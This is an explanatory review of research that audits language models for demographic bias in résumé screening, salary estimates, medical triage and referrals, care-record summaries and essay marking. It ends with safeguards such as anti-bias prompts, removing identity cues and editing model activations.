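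A yes-or-no answer can also miss differences between candidates. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested whether four recent models were ready to screen résumés. They wrote 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India, starting from a candidate who met every requirement and removing or adding up to three qualifications. When they removed three required qualifications, one model, Nemotron-3-Ultra, gave lower scores out of 100 for all 14 jobs, but its rate of "shortlist" answers fell for only two. So a candidate's name could also affect a model's assessment without changing its answer from "yes" to "no".

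Roy and colleagues therefore used scores when they tested names. Surnames associated with India's Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups that the constitution protects, made no statistically significant difference to any of the four models' scores. The researchers also compared first names associated with White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and South Asian men and women, and found 29 significant differences, all in Nemotron-3-Ultra. Its median score for one orthopaedic surgeon's résumé was 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names.

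The order of candidates had a clearer effect than their names. All four models picked the stronger of two candidates more often when that candidate came second. When the stronger candidate came first, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked them less than half the time. Vohra and Ravikiran instead found an advantage for candidates at the top of the list, so an employer cannot assume which position helps.

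### More likely to be hired, but for less pay

The same model can favour women on one question and men on another. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave models from 2023 the same 120 résumés under different names and pronouns. In separate requests, they asked how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them and what to pay them. Across all the models, women were about 14% more likely to be hired than otherwise identical men, and the models usually rated the women more qualified. Yet all the models except GPT-4 and Gemini recommended lower pay for women on average. The gap was under three cents in the dollar across all industries but reached 11 cents in the worst case, for consulting jobs.

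In these results, models from 2023 already favoured women in hiring decisions, which complicates the account of a change between generations. The results also show why an employer that uses a model for both screening and pay needs to test it on both.

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found a similar pay gap in a larger experiment. They took 2,484 anonymous résumés from a public collection and made twelve versions of each with the same work history, education and skills. The versions represented a man and a woman from each of six groups: Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic, Native American and White. Five models estimated a salary for each version, suggested ten jobs and wrote a short recommendation. Each model did these tasks once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once in the role of a senior expert with fairness training.

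In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%. The gap ranged from $756 to $2,715 a year. It favoured men in every racial group and persisted with the senior role. Differences between racial groups varied much more from model to model. With the recruiter role, 19 of 30 racial comparisons were significant for GPT-3.5, but none were for Llama.

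The experiment does not show whether the strongest models of late 2026 estimate lower pay for women, because it tested older or smaller ones. OpenAI has retired GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and the Llama and Mistral models are small enough for a company to run on its own computers.

### Separating names from descriptions

The male and female versions of the résumés also differed in more than the candidate's apparent sex. One résumé belonged either to "Mrs. Emily Walker (she/her)", an "understanding" professional and "people manager", or to "Mr. Ryan Allen (he/him)", a "technical" professional and "technical lead". A model might estimate a higher salary for a technical lead than for a people manager, whatever the person's sex.

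To separate the two influences, Keita and colleagues took 300 of the résumés and swapped the descriptions. This produced four versions of each candidate, including a woman with the male-coded description and a man with the female-coded one. Let S be the estimated salary, with a first letter for the name, title and pronouns and a second for the description, so that S(m,f) is the estimate for a man with a female-coded description. Each effect is an average of two comparisons:

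name effect = ½ × {[S(m,m) − S(f,m)] + [S(m,f) − S(f,f)]}

description effect = ½ × {[S(m,m) − S(m,f)] + [S(f,m) − S(f,f)]}

The two effects add up to S(m,m) − S(f,f), the full gap between the original versions. The next table shows both effects as percentages of the average estimate for the original female versions. All the description effects are statistically significant, but the name effects are significant only where marked with an asterisk.

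| Model and role | Name, title and pronouns | Description | Full gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, recruiter | −0.41 | +1.03 | +0.62 |
| DeepSeek, recruiter | +1.47* | +1.03 | +2.50 |
| Llama, recruiter | +1.33* | +2.34 | +3.67 |
| Mistral, recruiter | +1.19* | +2.48 | +3.67 |
| GPT-4o-mini, senior expert | −0.19 | +1.49 | +1.29 |
| DeepSeek, senior expert | +0.45 | +1.51 | +1.96 |
| Llama, senior expert | +1.99* | +1.68 | +3.67 |
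| Mistral, senior expert | +0.47 | +2.85 | +3.32 |

Male-coded descriptions raised the estimate in all eight cases, but a male name, title and pronouns clearly raised it in only four. The headline figures of 0.98% to 2.82% therefore overstate how much the models responded to sex alone.

The two effects also raise different legal questions. Paying Ryan more than Emily for the same résumé and description would be disparate treatment. Paying more for "technical lead" than for "people manager" looks neutral and may be justified for some jobs, but it could still produce a disparate impact if women's applications more often contain wording like "people manager". The experiment cannot show how often women's applications differ in this way, because the researchers assigned the stereotyped phrases and had a language model write many of them.

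The added descriptions account for much of the apparent conflict between this experiment and Gao and colleagues' audit, which also included GPT-4o-mini. In the audit, where only the name indicated sex, the model favoured women for interviews. In the salary experiment it favoured men overall, but the name, title and pronouns alone gave men no significant advantage.

In the written recommendations, the models used warmer adjectives for the female versions and more assertive ones for the male versions. The descriptions again had the largest effect. The name, title and pronouns significantly changed the share of such adjectives in only one of 16 tests, and that change went against the stereotype. Part of the difference came from the models repeating words already in the résumé.

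### Summaries and searches

Before anyone scores a candidate, software may search a pool of résumés for those closest to the job advert. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, and the system ranks résumés by how similar their numbers are to the advert's. A recruiter may then read AI summaries of the top few. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested both stages with 1,700 résumés, 154 job adverts and ten models, using names associated with Black and White men and women.

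For the search stage, they measured exclusion, the share of top-ranked résumés that drop out of the top group after a change of name:

exclusion = résumés that leave the top n after the change / résumés originally in the top n

With a shortlist of five, changing the names on résumés to suggest a different race or sex removed about 46% of the shortlisted résumés on average. Swapping in another name from the same group had a very similar effect, and replacing line breaks with spaces made one model, mistral-embed, exclude 73% of its top five. Many of the résumés described similar technology jobs, so small changes in similarity scores could reorder them. Much of the 46% therefore reflects unstable rankings, which harm individual applicants but don't necessarily disadvantage a group.

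Some differences did have a consistent direction. Changing a man's name to a woman's pushed a résumé out of mistral-embed's top five 63% of the time, while the reverse change did so 28% of the time. When the researchers pooled all versions of the résumés and looked at the top tenth, White men were the largest group in 73% of mistral-embed's results. In results from Cohere's embed-english-v3.0, White women were the largest group 48% of the time and Black men 4%. An employer could therefore change which group has the advantage just by switching search models.

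Seshadri and colleagues compared the summaries on features such as reading ease, positive wording and length. They checked with HR staff that these features were reasonable proxies for readers' preferences. They found significant differences by race in up to 20% of their statistical tests and by gender in up to 3%. Each test covered many summaries, so these percentages are not the share of summaries that put someone at a disadvantage, and they do not measure how large the differences were.

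### The wording of the job advert

Most audits vary the candidate and keep the job advert the same. Kitahara and Yamaguchi, who work for a Japanese recruitment company, varied the advert as well. They had six small models rate, from 1 to 10, how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate whose profile explicitly stated their sex or race.

In the test of gender, 20 adverts used words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and 20 used words such as "collaborative" and "supportive". Women's average score was 6.72 for the competitive adverts and 7.53 for the supportive ones. Men's scores differed less, averaging 6.85 and 7.11. The researchers describe this as a penalty on women in competitive jobs, but women scored only 0.13 points below men for those jobs and 0.42 points above men for the supportive ones. The competitive adverts also had more senior-sounding titles, though hiding the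 titles only slightly reduced the difference in women's scores.

The test for race used two adverts for each of 20 jobs. One promised equal opportunity, and the other used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit", which research on elite hiring has linked to exclusion by race and class.

| Stated race | Inclusive advert | "Cultural fit" advert | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | 1.00 |
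| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | 2.20 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 | 1.97 |
| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 | 1.57 |

When the advert included the "cultural fit" wording, the scores of Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates fell furthest, which the researchers call a penalty on non-White candidates. But White candidates had the lowest average score under both adverts, so the wording removed most of the other groups' advantage without reversing it. The same model could therefore pass an audit with one advert and show a gap of more than a point between groups with another.

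Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to screening. Few applicants state their race on a CV, and a model may react differently to an explicit label than to a name. The models were also judging whether a job would suit a person, not whether the person was good enough for it, so a low score for a Black candidate might reflect an expectation that the employer would treat them badly.

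Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which realistic hiring details produced gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates. The prompt in Gao and colleagues' audit gave only basic details of each job, so the gaps they found may be smaller than those that arise when an employer adds pages of company information.

### Commercial screening products

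All these experiments tested models through prompts that the researchers wrote. A commercial product may add its own prompts, remove names, combine several models and set a cut-off for rejection, any of which could reduce or increase a disparity. Evidence about commercial products is scarcer, and *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, gives vendors' secrecy as one reason. It also distinguishes a tool's behavior from the outcome of the whole hiring process. A fair ranking does not ensure fair hiring if recruiters ignore part of the list. Applicants are suing one large vendor, Workday, over alleged bias in its screening software.

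Some of the evidence comes from companies that sell hiring tools. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025), written by employees of Eightfold, compares the company's matching product, Match Score, with nine general-purpose models. The researchers tested them on about 10,000 real pairings of candidates and jobs, after removing names and contact details. They counted a score at or above each model's median as a selection, then divided the lowest selection rate among racial groups by the highest. The ratio was 0.957 for Match Score and ranged from 0.640 to 0.809 for the general-purpose models.

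Eightfold stands to benefit from that result. The lowest ratio can also mislead readers about which groups are affected. GPT-4o's ratio of 0.774 compares Native American candidates with Asian ones, and its selection rates for Black and White candidates were much closer, at 65.9% and 68.5%. The candidates were real people with different qualifications, so a gap does not prove that a model was unfair. Still, the comparison could reveal disparities that persist without names, which a paired-profile audit would miss.

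*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), the largest independent study, analysed 4.2 million applications that the vendor pymetrics processed for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed. For each job, an algorithm compared their play with that of current employees and recommended or rejected each applicant. The system used older technology rather than a language model, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every algorithm it built.

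Across all jobs, the product recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White ones, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. When the researchers examined each job separately, 10.6% of jobs failed the rule for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin. About a quarter of Black applicants' applications were for those jobs. If the product had recommended Black applicants for those jobs at the rate of the most successful group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward. The true number may be higher, because only 40% of applicants stated their race and the researchers left out jobs with too little data.

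When many employers use the same vendor, the same person can also face similar judgements repeatedly. Of the people who applied for ten jobs through pymetrics, 4% were recommended for none of them, more than expected by chance. Bommasani and colleagues found no such excess in data from Kline and colleagues' field experiment, where employers made their decisions largely independently.

An employer cannot tell from a ratio of 0.90 across all of a vendor's clients whether its own vacancy is among the jobs that fail. To find out, it needs selection rates for each job from the vendor, as Bommasani and colleagues recommend.

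## What do tests in medicine, social care and schools find?

Most medical tests of AI use the paired-profile method from hiring tests and count any difference as bias. That standard fits medicine less well than hiring. An employer has no good reason to score the same CV differently for Daniel and Danielle, whereas sex, age and ancestry can affect which illness a patient is likely to have and which treatment is safe. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, found gender bias in 93.7% of the studies that assessed it. The figure does not show how large the differences were, which patients they harmed or whether any had a medical justification.

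### Emergency cases under 32 descriptions

Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a hospital group and medical school in New York, ran one of the largest tests. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions with the same clinical details but a different description of the patient's background. The models made more than 1.7 million recommendations about how urgent each case was, which tests and treatment the patient needed, and whether to assess the patient's mental health. The paper came out in April 2025, so all nine models are now well over a year old.

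Mount Sinai's own summary, *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), says the models "occasionally" changed their decisions. They recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further tests for low-income ones. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) add in *Same child, different risk* that the models directed patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care or invasive procedures more often than clinical reasoning supported.

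Down To Earth's *Health AI tools suggest more tests to high-income individuals* reports that the models recommended mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ patients six to seven times more often than clinically indicated. This figure compares the recommendations with clinical need, not with the recommendations for other patients, so part of the excess may come from the models referring too many patients of all kinds.

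Neither income nor homelessness is a protected characteristic under Britain's Equality Act, so a hospital that tested only for the characteristics in the Act would miss the difference in scans.

### Referrals that rise for one complaint and fall for another

Two later studies share authors with Omar's, and each covers one kind of complaint. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025) used 100 cases generated by an OpenAI model and checked by two senior specialists. Ten models received each case in 34 versions, one with no social description and 33 with descriptions such as "low-income" or "Black transgender woman". For each version, the models judged whether the bowel disease was functional and whether the patient needed more tests, an endoscopy or a mental-health referral.

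The largest and most frequent differences were in answers to the referral question. Compared with the version with no description, the odds of a referral were 1.63 times as high for homeless Black patients, 1.50 times as high for Black transgender women and 1.49 times as high for low-income patients. The referral rate rises by less than the odds. If the models referred 20% of patients without a description, a ratio of 1.63 would mean that they referred about 29% of homeless Black patients.

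Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, used a similar design with twelve models and just over two million answers, but found the opposite of Omar's earlier results for both mental-health referrals and scans. The models referred homeless patients for mental-health care 7.7 percentage points less often than patients without a sociodemographic description, and Black transgender women 12.2 points less often. They recommended brain imaging 4 points more often for low-income patients.

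Homeless people have higher rates of mental illness, which might justify extra referrals, but this would hardly explain why the same description raises referrals for bowel complaints and lowers them for dizziness. It is also unclear which result is worse for the patient, since a referral can bring help or can mean that a doctor has put a physical complaint down to psychology. The two studies used different sets of models, so the complaint may not be the only reason for the reversal, but a hospital cannot assume that a result from one clinic holds in another. In the dizziness study, the differences were largest when the cause was uncertain and shrank when the case notes gave clearer diagnostic information.

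### Triage

Triage staff decide who sees a doctor first, so moving one patient up the queue moves someone else down. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) took real emergency patients from a public hospital dataset and wrote 12 versions of each, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial groups. After they removed patients with too little data, 2,280 scenarios remained. Seven models rated each scenario from 1 (needs life-saving treatment immediately) to 5 (not urgent). The averages below are for men and women of all races.

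| Model | Men | Women | Significant difference by sex? | By race? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2.48 | 2.49 | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.86 | 2.87 | No | No |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.76 | 2.65 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 3.02 | 3.06 | No | Yes |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2.59 | 2.44 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 2.95 | 2.68 | Yes | Yes |
| o3-mini | 2.87 | 2.87 | No | No |

All three significant differences by sex gave women higher priority. The widest gap between any two groups in GPT-4o-mini's ratings was about two-thirds of a level, between Native Hawaiian women (2.38) and White men (3.05). Lee and colleagues describe White men as the least favoured group across all the models, but by their own averages this is true of only three of the seven, and in one of those White men tied with Asian men. The pattern is contrary to the usual disparities in healthcare. Lee and colleagues suggest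 that developers' post-training caused it, as researchers have also proposed for the reversed gaps in hiring.

Asking a model to reason before it answered usually reduced the differences. GPT-4o-mini's gap between Native Hawaiian women and White men fell to about a quarter of a level. Claude 3 Sonnet no longer showed any significant difference, but GPT-4o still did.

A model can also treat every group alike and still be wrong about all of them. In a separate test on 1,000 real patients, o3-mini rated 43% as less urgent than the triage nurse had. Some of the nurses' ratings will have been mistaken, but probably too few to explain the difference.

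ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched for the public in January 2026, had a similar result. University of Nebraska Medical Center's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes a test in which researchers presented 60 clinician-written cases under 16 conditions each, for 960 responses. The tool rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were, including cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that can kill within days. The researchers detected no effect of race or gender, but TechBriefly (2026) reports that their confidence intervals were too wide to rule out differences that would matter to patients.

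Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports that, in the same test, the tool shifted strongly towards less urgent advice when a case included remarks that minimised the symptoms (odds ratio 11.7). If people in one group tend to play down their symptoms more than others, the tool could send them home more often without reacting to their identity. That would be a disparate impact, and finding it would take records of real conversations, because swapping labels would not reveal it.

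### Diagnoses and nursing plans

Triage gives each patient a single score, but other tests looked at longer outputs, where a difference can be harder to interpret. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, asked three Chinese models for ranked lists of diagnoses in 19 published teaching cases. They varied the patient's sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance. In 11 of the 19 cases, at least one of these details significantly changed the rank of the correct diagnosis. Sex had an effect in eight cases and education in three. Insured patients did consistently better, but no other group had a consistent advantage across the cases.

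In some of their other results, however, the models more often suggested sending ethnic minority, low-income and uninsured patients to another hospital, which the researchers interpret as a possible refusal to treat them. The models also recommended pain medication more often for men.

Bai, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases*, asked GPT-4 for 9,600 nursing care plans for a heart patient who becomes distressed and insults the nurse after a failed attempt to insert a drip. They described the patient in 96 ways, varying sex, age, income, education and urban or rural residence. They requested 100 plans for each description and recorded which of eight themes each plan covered.

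Plans for women were 10% less likely than plans for men to cover safety management, and 14% less likely to propose staff training or a review of the incident. Plans for people aged 65 or over were 33% more likely to cover pain and medication, and 62% more likely to involve the family. Coverage of communication and emotional support did not differ by any characteristic, but more than 99.9% of plans included them, so there was almost no room for a difference.

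Two senior nurses also scored 500 of the plans from 1 to 5. They rated plans for men 0.34 points higher on safety than plans for women, a sizeable gap when the average was about 4.5. Completeness and clinical applicability did not differ significantly by sex, and the patient's education made no significant difference to any score. The nurses rated plans for low-income patients as more complete than those for middle-income patients, so the differences did not all favour the better-off. The experiment used a single scenario and a model first released in 2023, so it is a poor guide to nursing plans in general. It does show that counting themes is not enough, because plans that cover the same topics can differ in safety.

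### What summaries of care records leave out

A summary can also disadvantage someone by leaving things out. Rickman, a researcher at the London School of Economics, measured this more directly in a test of English social-care records. The test began with 2,030 descriptions of older people's needs, written by social workers between 2010 and 2020. The selection excluded duplicates, very long texts and any record that would not make sense if the person's sex were changed, such as one that mentioned a mastectomy or domestic violence.

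Llama 3 then rewrote each remaining record, turning "Mrs Smith" into "Mr Smith" and "lady" into "gentleman". Rickman kept a pair only if both versions had the same number of sentences and the same number of words in each sentence, not counting gendered words. That left 617 pairs, 361 of them originally about women. Llama 3, Gemma and two models from 2019, BART and T5, summarised both versions at six length limits.

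Because the two sets of records used the same clinical words equally often, any difference in the summaries had to come from the summariser. For Gemma, the counts included these:

| Word or topic in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| "text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |
| "despite" | 753 | 478 |
| "unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| Physical-health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
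| Mental-health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |

The word "text" is so common in women's summaries because Gemma tended to open them by describing the document ("The text describes...") and to open men's by describing the person. "Despite" usually introduced a statement that a woman was managing well in spite of her impairments. The overall difference in the use of health terms was modest, at about 5% for physical health and 8% for mental health, but some omissions were serious. One man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the matching summary for a woman mentioned only "health complications". Another summary said a man had a serious fall and a fractured bone in his neck, while the woman's version referred to her current situation and healthcare needs.

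The gap in Gemma's summaries came mainly from leaving out women's conditions rather than inventing illnesses for men. Rickman searched the records and summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases, across all four models, where a summary named a condition missing from the record.

Newer models were not reliably fairer than older ones. Gemma's word choices differed by sex more often than BART's or T5's, although Gemma was five years newer. Llama 3 showed no significant difference, but this may depend on the task, since Rickman cites other research that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised material from Wikipedia.

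### Marking and feedback in schools

Researchers can test AI essay marking much as they test AI hiring scores. Warr asked ChatGPT 3.5 to score identical pieces of writing, varying the race, social class and type of school of the supposed author, an American eighth-grader (aged about 13 or 14). *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a review of research on AI in education, reports that the scores changed with all three, though the bias was subtle. The experiment shows that an AI marking tool can respond to a pupil's background. OpenAI has since retired that model, and the result doesn't show whether the tools schools use now do the same.

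Removing the pupil's name may not prevent biased marking, since language models can pick up demographic cues from the way someone writes. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore uses writing style as the identity cue, without any demographic labels, and compares marks in mathematics, programming and essays. The choice of subjects matters because informal English should not lower a pupil's mark for a correct solution to an equation, but it may justify a lower mark in an essay meant to demonstrate formal writing.

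Comments on a pupil's work are harder to judge than marks. *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025) cites experiments in which GPT-4 often gave privileged pupils more encouraging, open-ended comments and marginalised pupils more directive ones focused on compliance. Human teachers sometimes err in the other direction. *Marked Pedagogies* (2026) describes research in which teachers, especially White teachers, overpraised minority pupils' work and withheld substantial criticism for fear of seeming racist.

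A test that scored only how positive the comments were would count that overpraise as an advantage, even though the pupil would not learn how to improve the essay. Counting the specific, correct suggestions in each set of comments would be more informative.

### When identical outputs are wrong

Paired tests rest on an assumption that Lee and colleagues write as an equation. If x is the clinical information, and a and b are two demographic descriptions, a model f treats the two patients equally when:

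f(x, a) = f(x, b)

They adopt this as a working assumption because American triage guidelines set no separate rules by race or sex, while acknowledging that sex in particular may sometimes justify a different decision. What a patient needs is the correct output, y, for the person they are:

f(x, a) = y(x, a) and f(x, b) = y(x, b)

A model can satisfy both conditions only if the right answer is the same for both patients. In hiring tests, researchers can usually assume the answer is the same, but in medical tests they have to establish this case by case or, as Rickman did, drop records in which sex changes the meaning.

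Advice about body weight should sometimes differ by ethnicity. British clinical guidance generally counts an adult as overweight from a body mass index (BMI) of 25, but from 23 for people with a South Asian background, because they tend to develop diabetes and heart disease at lower weights. Suppose a White man and a man with a South Asian background, both with a BMI of 24.2, ask a hospital's chatbot whether their weight is a health risk. The chatbot should tell the White man that his weight is in the healthy range and the South Asian man that his is not. A paired audit would record this correct advice as a racial difference, but would pass a chatbot that reassured both men, even though that is bad advice for the South Asian man.

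Pain relief is a case where a model should give the same answer regardless of the patient's race. Wang and colleagues cite research in which the outputs of four commercial models included debunked claims about race, such as that Black people have different pain thresholds. Suppose two patients have the same broken wrist and the same pain score, and a model suggests a weaker painkiller for the Black patient. That difference would be based on a false claim, and a rule requiring equal outputs would rightly forbid it.

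Many cases are less clear, because a real difference between populations may not justify judging two individuals differently. Wang and colleagues asked seven models, most of them from the past year or so, which of two ten-year-olds had the higher risk of obesity. The children differed in one characteristic, and the prompt stated that "all other conditions are equal". They asked about six areas, such as diet, sleep and family history, and took the majority answer from three attempts. The table shows the number of areas in which each model chose the child named in the column when both children had the same risk factor.

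| Model | Black, not White | Hispanic, not White | Low-income, not high-income |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Thinking | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Grok-4.1 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Qwen-3.5 Plus | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Black and Hispanic children in the United States have higher rates of obesity than White children. But researchers attribute much of that gap to circumstances such as income, local food shops and access to healthcare, which the prompt described as equal. Choosing the Black child therefore treats race as if it were the cause. GPT-5.3 Instant mostly answered that the risks were equal, which fits the question as asked. But Wang and colleagues point out that it may simply have learned to avoid the subject of race, which could hide useful information from a clinic deciding where to offer help.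 The question "Which child has a higher risk?" also encourages the model to pick one, whereas a parent would more likely ask about a single child.

Models can also exaggerate or reverse a real difference between groups. Sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, is more common among Black Americans than White ones, but Lee and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4 made the patient Black in 97% of the sarcoidosis cases it wrote. Liu and colleagues found that the Chinese model Ernie made 79% of its patients with high blood pressure male, when the national figure is 42%. *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models* compares invented patient records with the real distribution of each disease between the sexes, rather than with an equal split, which would be the wrong target for diseases like these. Four of the models it tested matched the real distribution for only two of 20 diseases, preeclampsia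 (a complication of pregnancy) and prostate cancer.

A hospital rule that "the tool must give the same output regardless of race or sex" would therefore prohibit the correct advice about BMI. Staff could comply by deleting race and sex from every request, but the South Asian patient would then get the wrong threshold. Lee and colleagues also warn that hiding demographic details is not a simple fix.

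It would be safer to have clinicians sort the test cases before testing, according to whether a named guideline makes a characteristic relevant. Where one does, the clinicians would write down the correct output for each group, and the tester would count errors against those answers. In all other cases, the outputs would have to be the same for every group. A school could do the same for marking, for example by specifying that the tool must ignore spelling only for dyslexic pupils who have that adjustment.

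The requirement to name a guideline matters because people also defended the false claims about pain as "medically relevant". Guidelines can still be wrong. American laboratories adjusted kidney-function results for Black patients for years, until a task force of kidney specialists recommended in 2021 that they stop. The hospital would need to review its list of permitted differences and rerun the affected cases whenever the medical evidence changes.

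## Which safeguards reduce biased outputs, and does human review catch them?

An institution that finds an unjustified gap between groups in its tool's outputs has four main ways to reduce it. The institution can tell the model not to discriminate, remove identity cues from the input, change the model's internal activity, or have a person review each output. Many policies require human review.

### Telling the model not to discriminate

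The easiest safeguard to add is an instruction in the prompt. A model bases its answer on everything in the prompt, so a sentence about fairness can shift the answer just as a person's name can. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, cite two studies from 2023 in which such instructions largely removed racial and gender gaps. They then tested whether the instructions still worked in conditions closer to real recruitment.

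They took just over 100 real résumés from IT workers and gave each one names and pronouns suggesting a Black or White man or woman. Seven models decided whether to interview each candidate, answering only "yes" or "no". Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions:

1. A reminder that discrimination is illegal.
2. A warning against favouring or penalising any group, with a mention of legal consequences.
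3. An instruction to check for hidden assumptions.
4. A long statement on equal opportunity, which also warned against favouring any group.

When the prompt contained little else, the average racial gap was below 2 percentage points for every model, although GPT-4o already favoured women by nearly 4 points.

The researchers then added a company's name, the job's location and text from the company's careers page. With Meta's details, the average gap in favour of Black candidates rose to 6.6 points for GPT-4o, 8.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 8.9 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 11.6 for Mistral Small. The same four models favoured women by about 3 to 7 points. Under the second instruction, which forbids favouring disadvantaged groups, Gemini still accepted 53% of Black candidates and 42% of White ones.

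Asking the models for a short explanation before the answer reduced the racial gap to almost nothing for Gemini and to about 4 points for GPT-4o. The gaps widened again when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of applicants. With that limit and the first instruction, GPT-4o accepted 35% of women and 22% of men. Similar gaps remained after the researchers deleted Meta's diversity statements, so the statements were not the cause.

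Karvonen and Marks describe these interactions as unpredictable, but the acceptance rates they report may partly explain them. With the short prompts, the models accepted most candidates, so few were close enough to the borderline for a name to change the decision. Mistral's acceptance rates fell from 81–91% to 30–53% once the prompt included Meta's details. Employers should therefore test a tool at the selection rate they will use.

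All the published results were obtained with one of the four instructions in place. They show that a gap can persist despite an instruction, but not how large it would have been without one. An anti-bias prompt may still be worth including, as long as nobody treats it as proof of fairness.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* is a partial replication. It used the same collection of résumés with seven models, including the newer GPT-4.1 and Grok 4.1 Fast, and let them reason before answering. Five models favoured women and five favoured candidates with cues associated with Black applicants, by about 3 to 5 points. Newer models might do better, but Gao and colleagues tested theirs only with short prompts, and short prompts also made the 2025 models look fair.

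### Removing identity cues

Removing names from résumés prevents a model from responding to them, but other details can still suggest an applicant's race. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from their test résumés and added membership of an alumni network from Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, or from Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly White. Gemma-3 12B and Mistral Small both favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges by an average of 7.6 points. The colleges may also differ in prestige, so race may not explain the whole gap.

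*Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested less obvious clues to ethnicity and gender in Singapore. The researchers wrote 100 nameless résumés and made 40 versions of each, keeping the qualifications the same but changing the languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies to suggest a man or woman who was Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian. Models could identify both ethnicity and gender almost perfectly. Removing the languages reduced one model's score for identifying ethnicity from 0.97 to 0.13, where 1 is perfect. Gender was revealed by several weaker clues together. The score for identifying it was 0.47 with languages alone, 0.77 after adding activities, 0.86 after also adding volunteering and 0.98 after also adding hobbies.

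Across 18 models, résumés with clues suggesting Chinese and Caucasian men generally did best, and those suggesting Malay and Indian women did worst. The average gap between the best and worst groups was 6 to 7 points, and asking the models for an explanation did not reliably reduce it. The researchers chose stereotypical clues, such as robotics clubs for men and baking for women, so gaps on ordinary résumés may be smaller.

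An employer could delete these sections too, but some of the information is relevant to the job. Robotics may be useful experience for an engineer, and a council may need a social worker who speaks Tamil. Tan and colleagues excluded jobs that required a particular language, yet when language was the only difference, the Chinese-associated version won most often in all four models tested. It seems sensible to keep a language only if the job description asks for it. Wording is harder to remove, and phrases such as "people manager" changed the salary estimates in the experiment by Keita and colleagues regardless of the candidate's name.

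Removing cues such as gender can also make a system less accurate. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the European Commission's research centre, describes software built to predict how well people would perform in simulated jobs and loans. Dropping gender and nationality reduced its accuracy from about 91% to 85%. That loss does not justify using either trait, because marking down a woman for women's average results is disparate treatment. In medicine, however, the trait itself can be relevant, as with the lower BMI threshold for people with a South Asian background.

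### Changing the model's internal activity

Karvonen and Marks also tried to stop the model from using race and gender at all. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every word, or part of a word, as a long list of numbers called an activation. Traits such as gender often correspond to a direction in these numbers, so that a text about a woman scores lower along it and a text about a man scores higher. The researchers' edit moves every text to the same neutral point along that direction. For race, it works as follows:

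1. Run the model on short fictional scenarios about White and Black people, and average the activations for each group at each layer. Call the averages *w* and *k*.
2. Subtract *k* from *w*, divide each number by its usual variation, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction, *u*.
3. Measure how far each group's average lies along *u*, and take the midpoint, *b* = ½ × (*w·u* + *k·u*).
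4. When the model reads a real résumé, replace each activation *v* with *v′* = *v* − (*v·u* − *b*)*u*.

Suppose the White average scores 6 along the direction and the Black average scores 2, so the midpoint is 4. If a word in a résumé scores 5.5, the edit subtracts 1.5 to bring it to the midpoint and leaves everything at right angles to that direction unchanged. The researchers applied the same correction for gender, at every layer and every position in the text.

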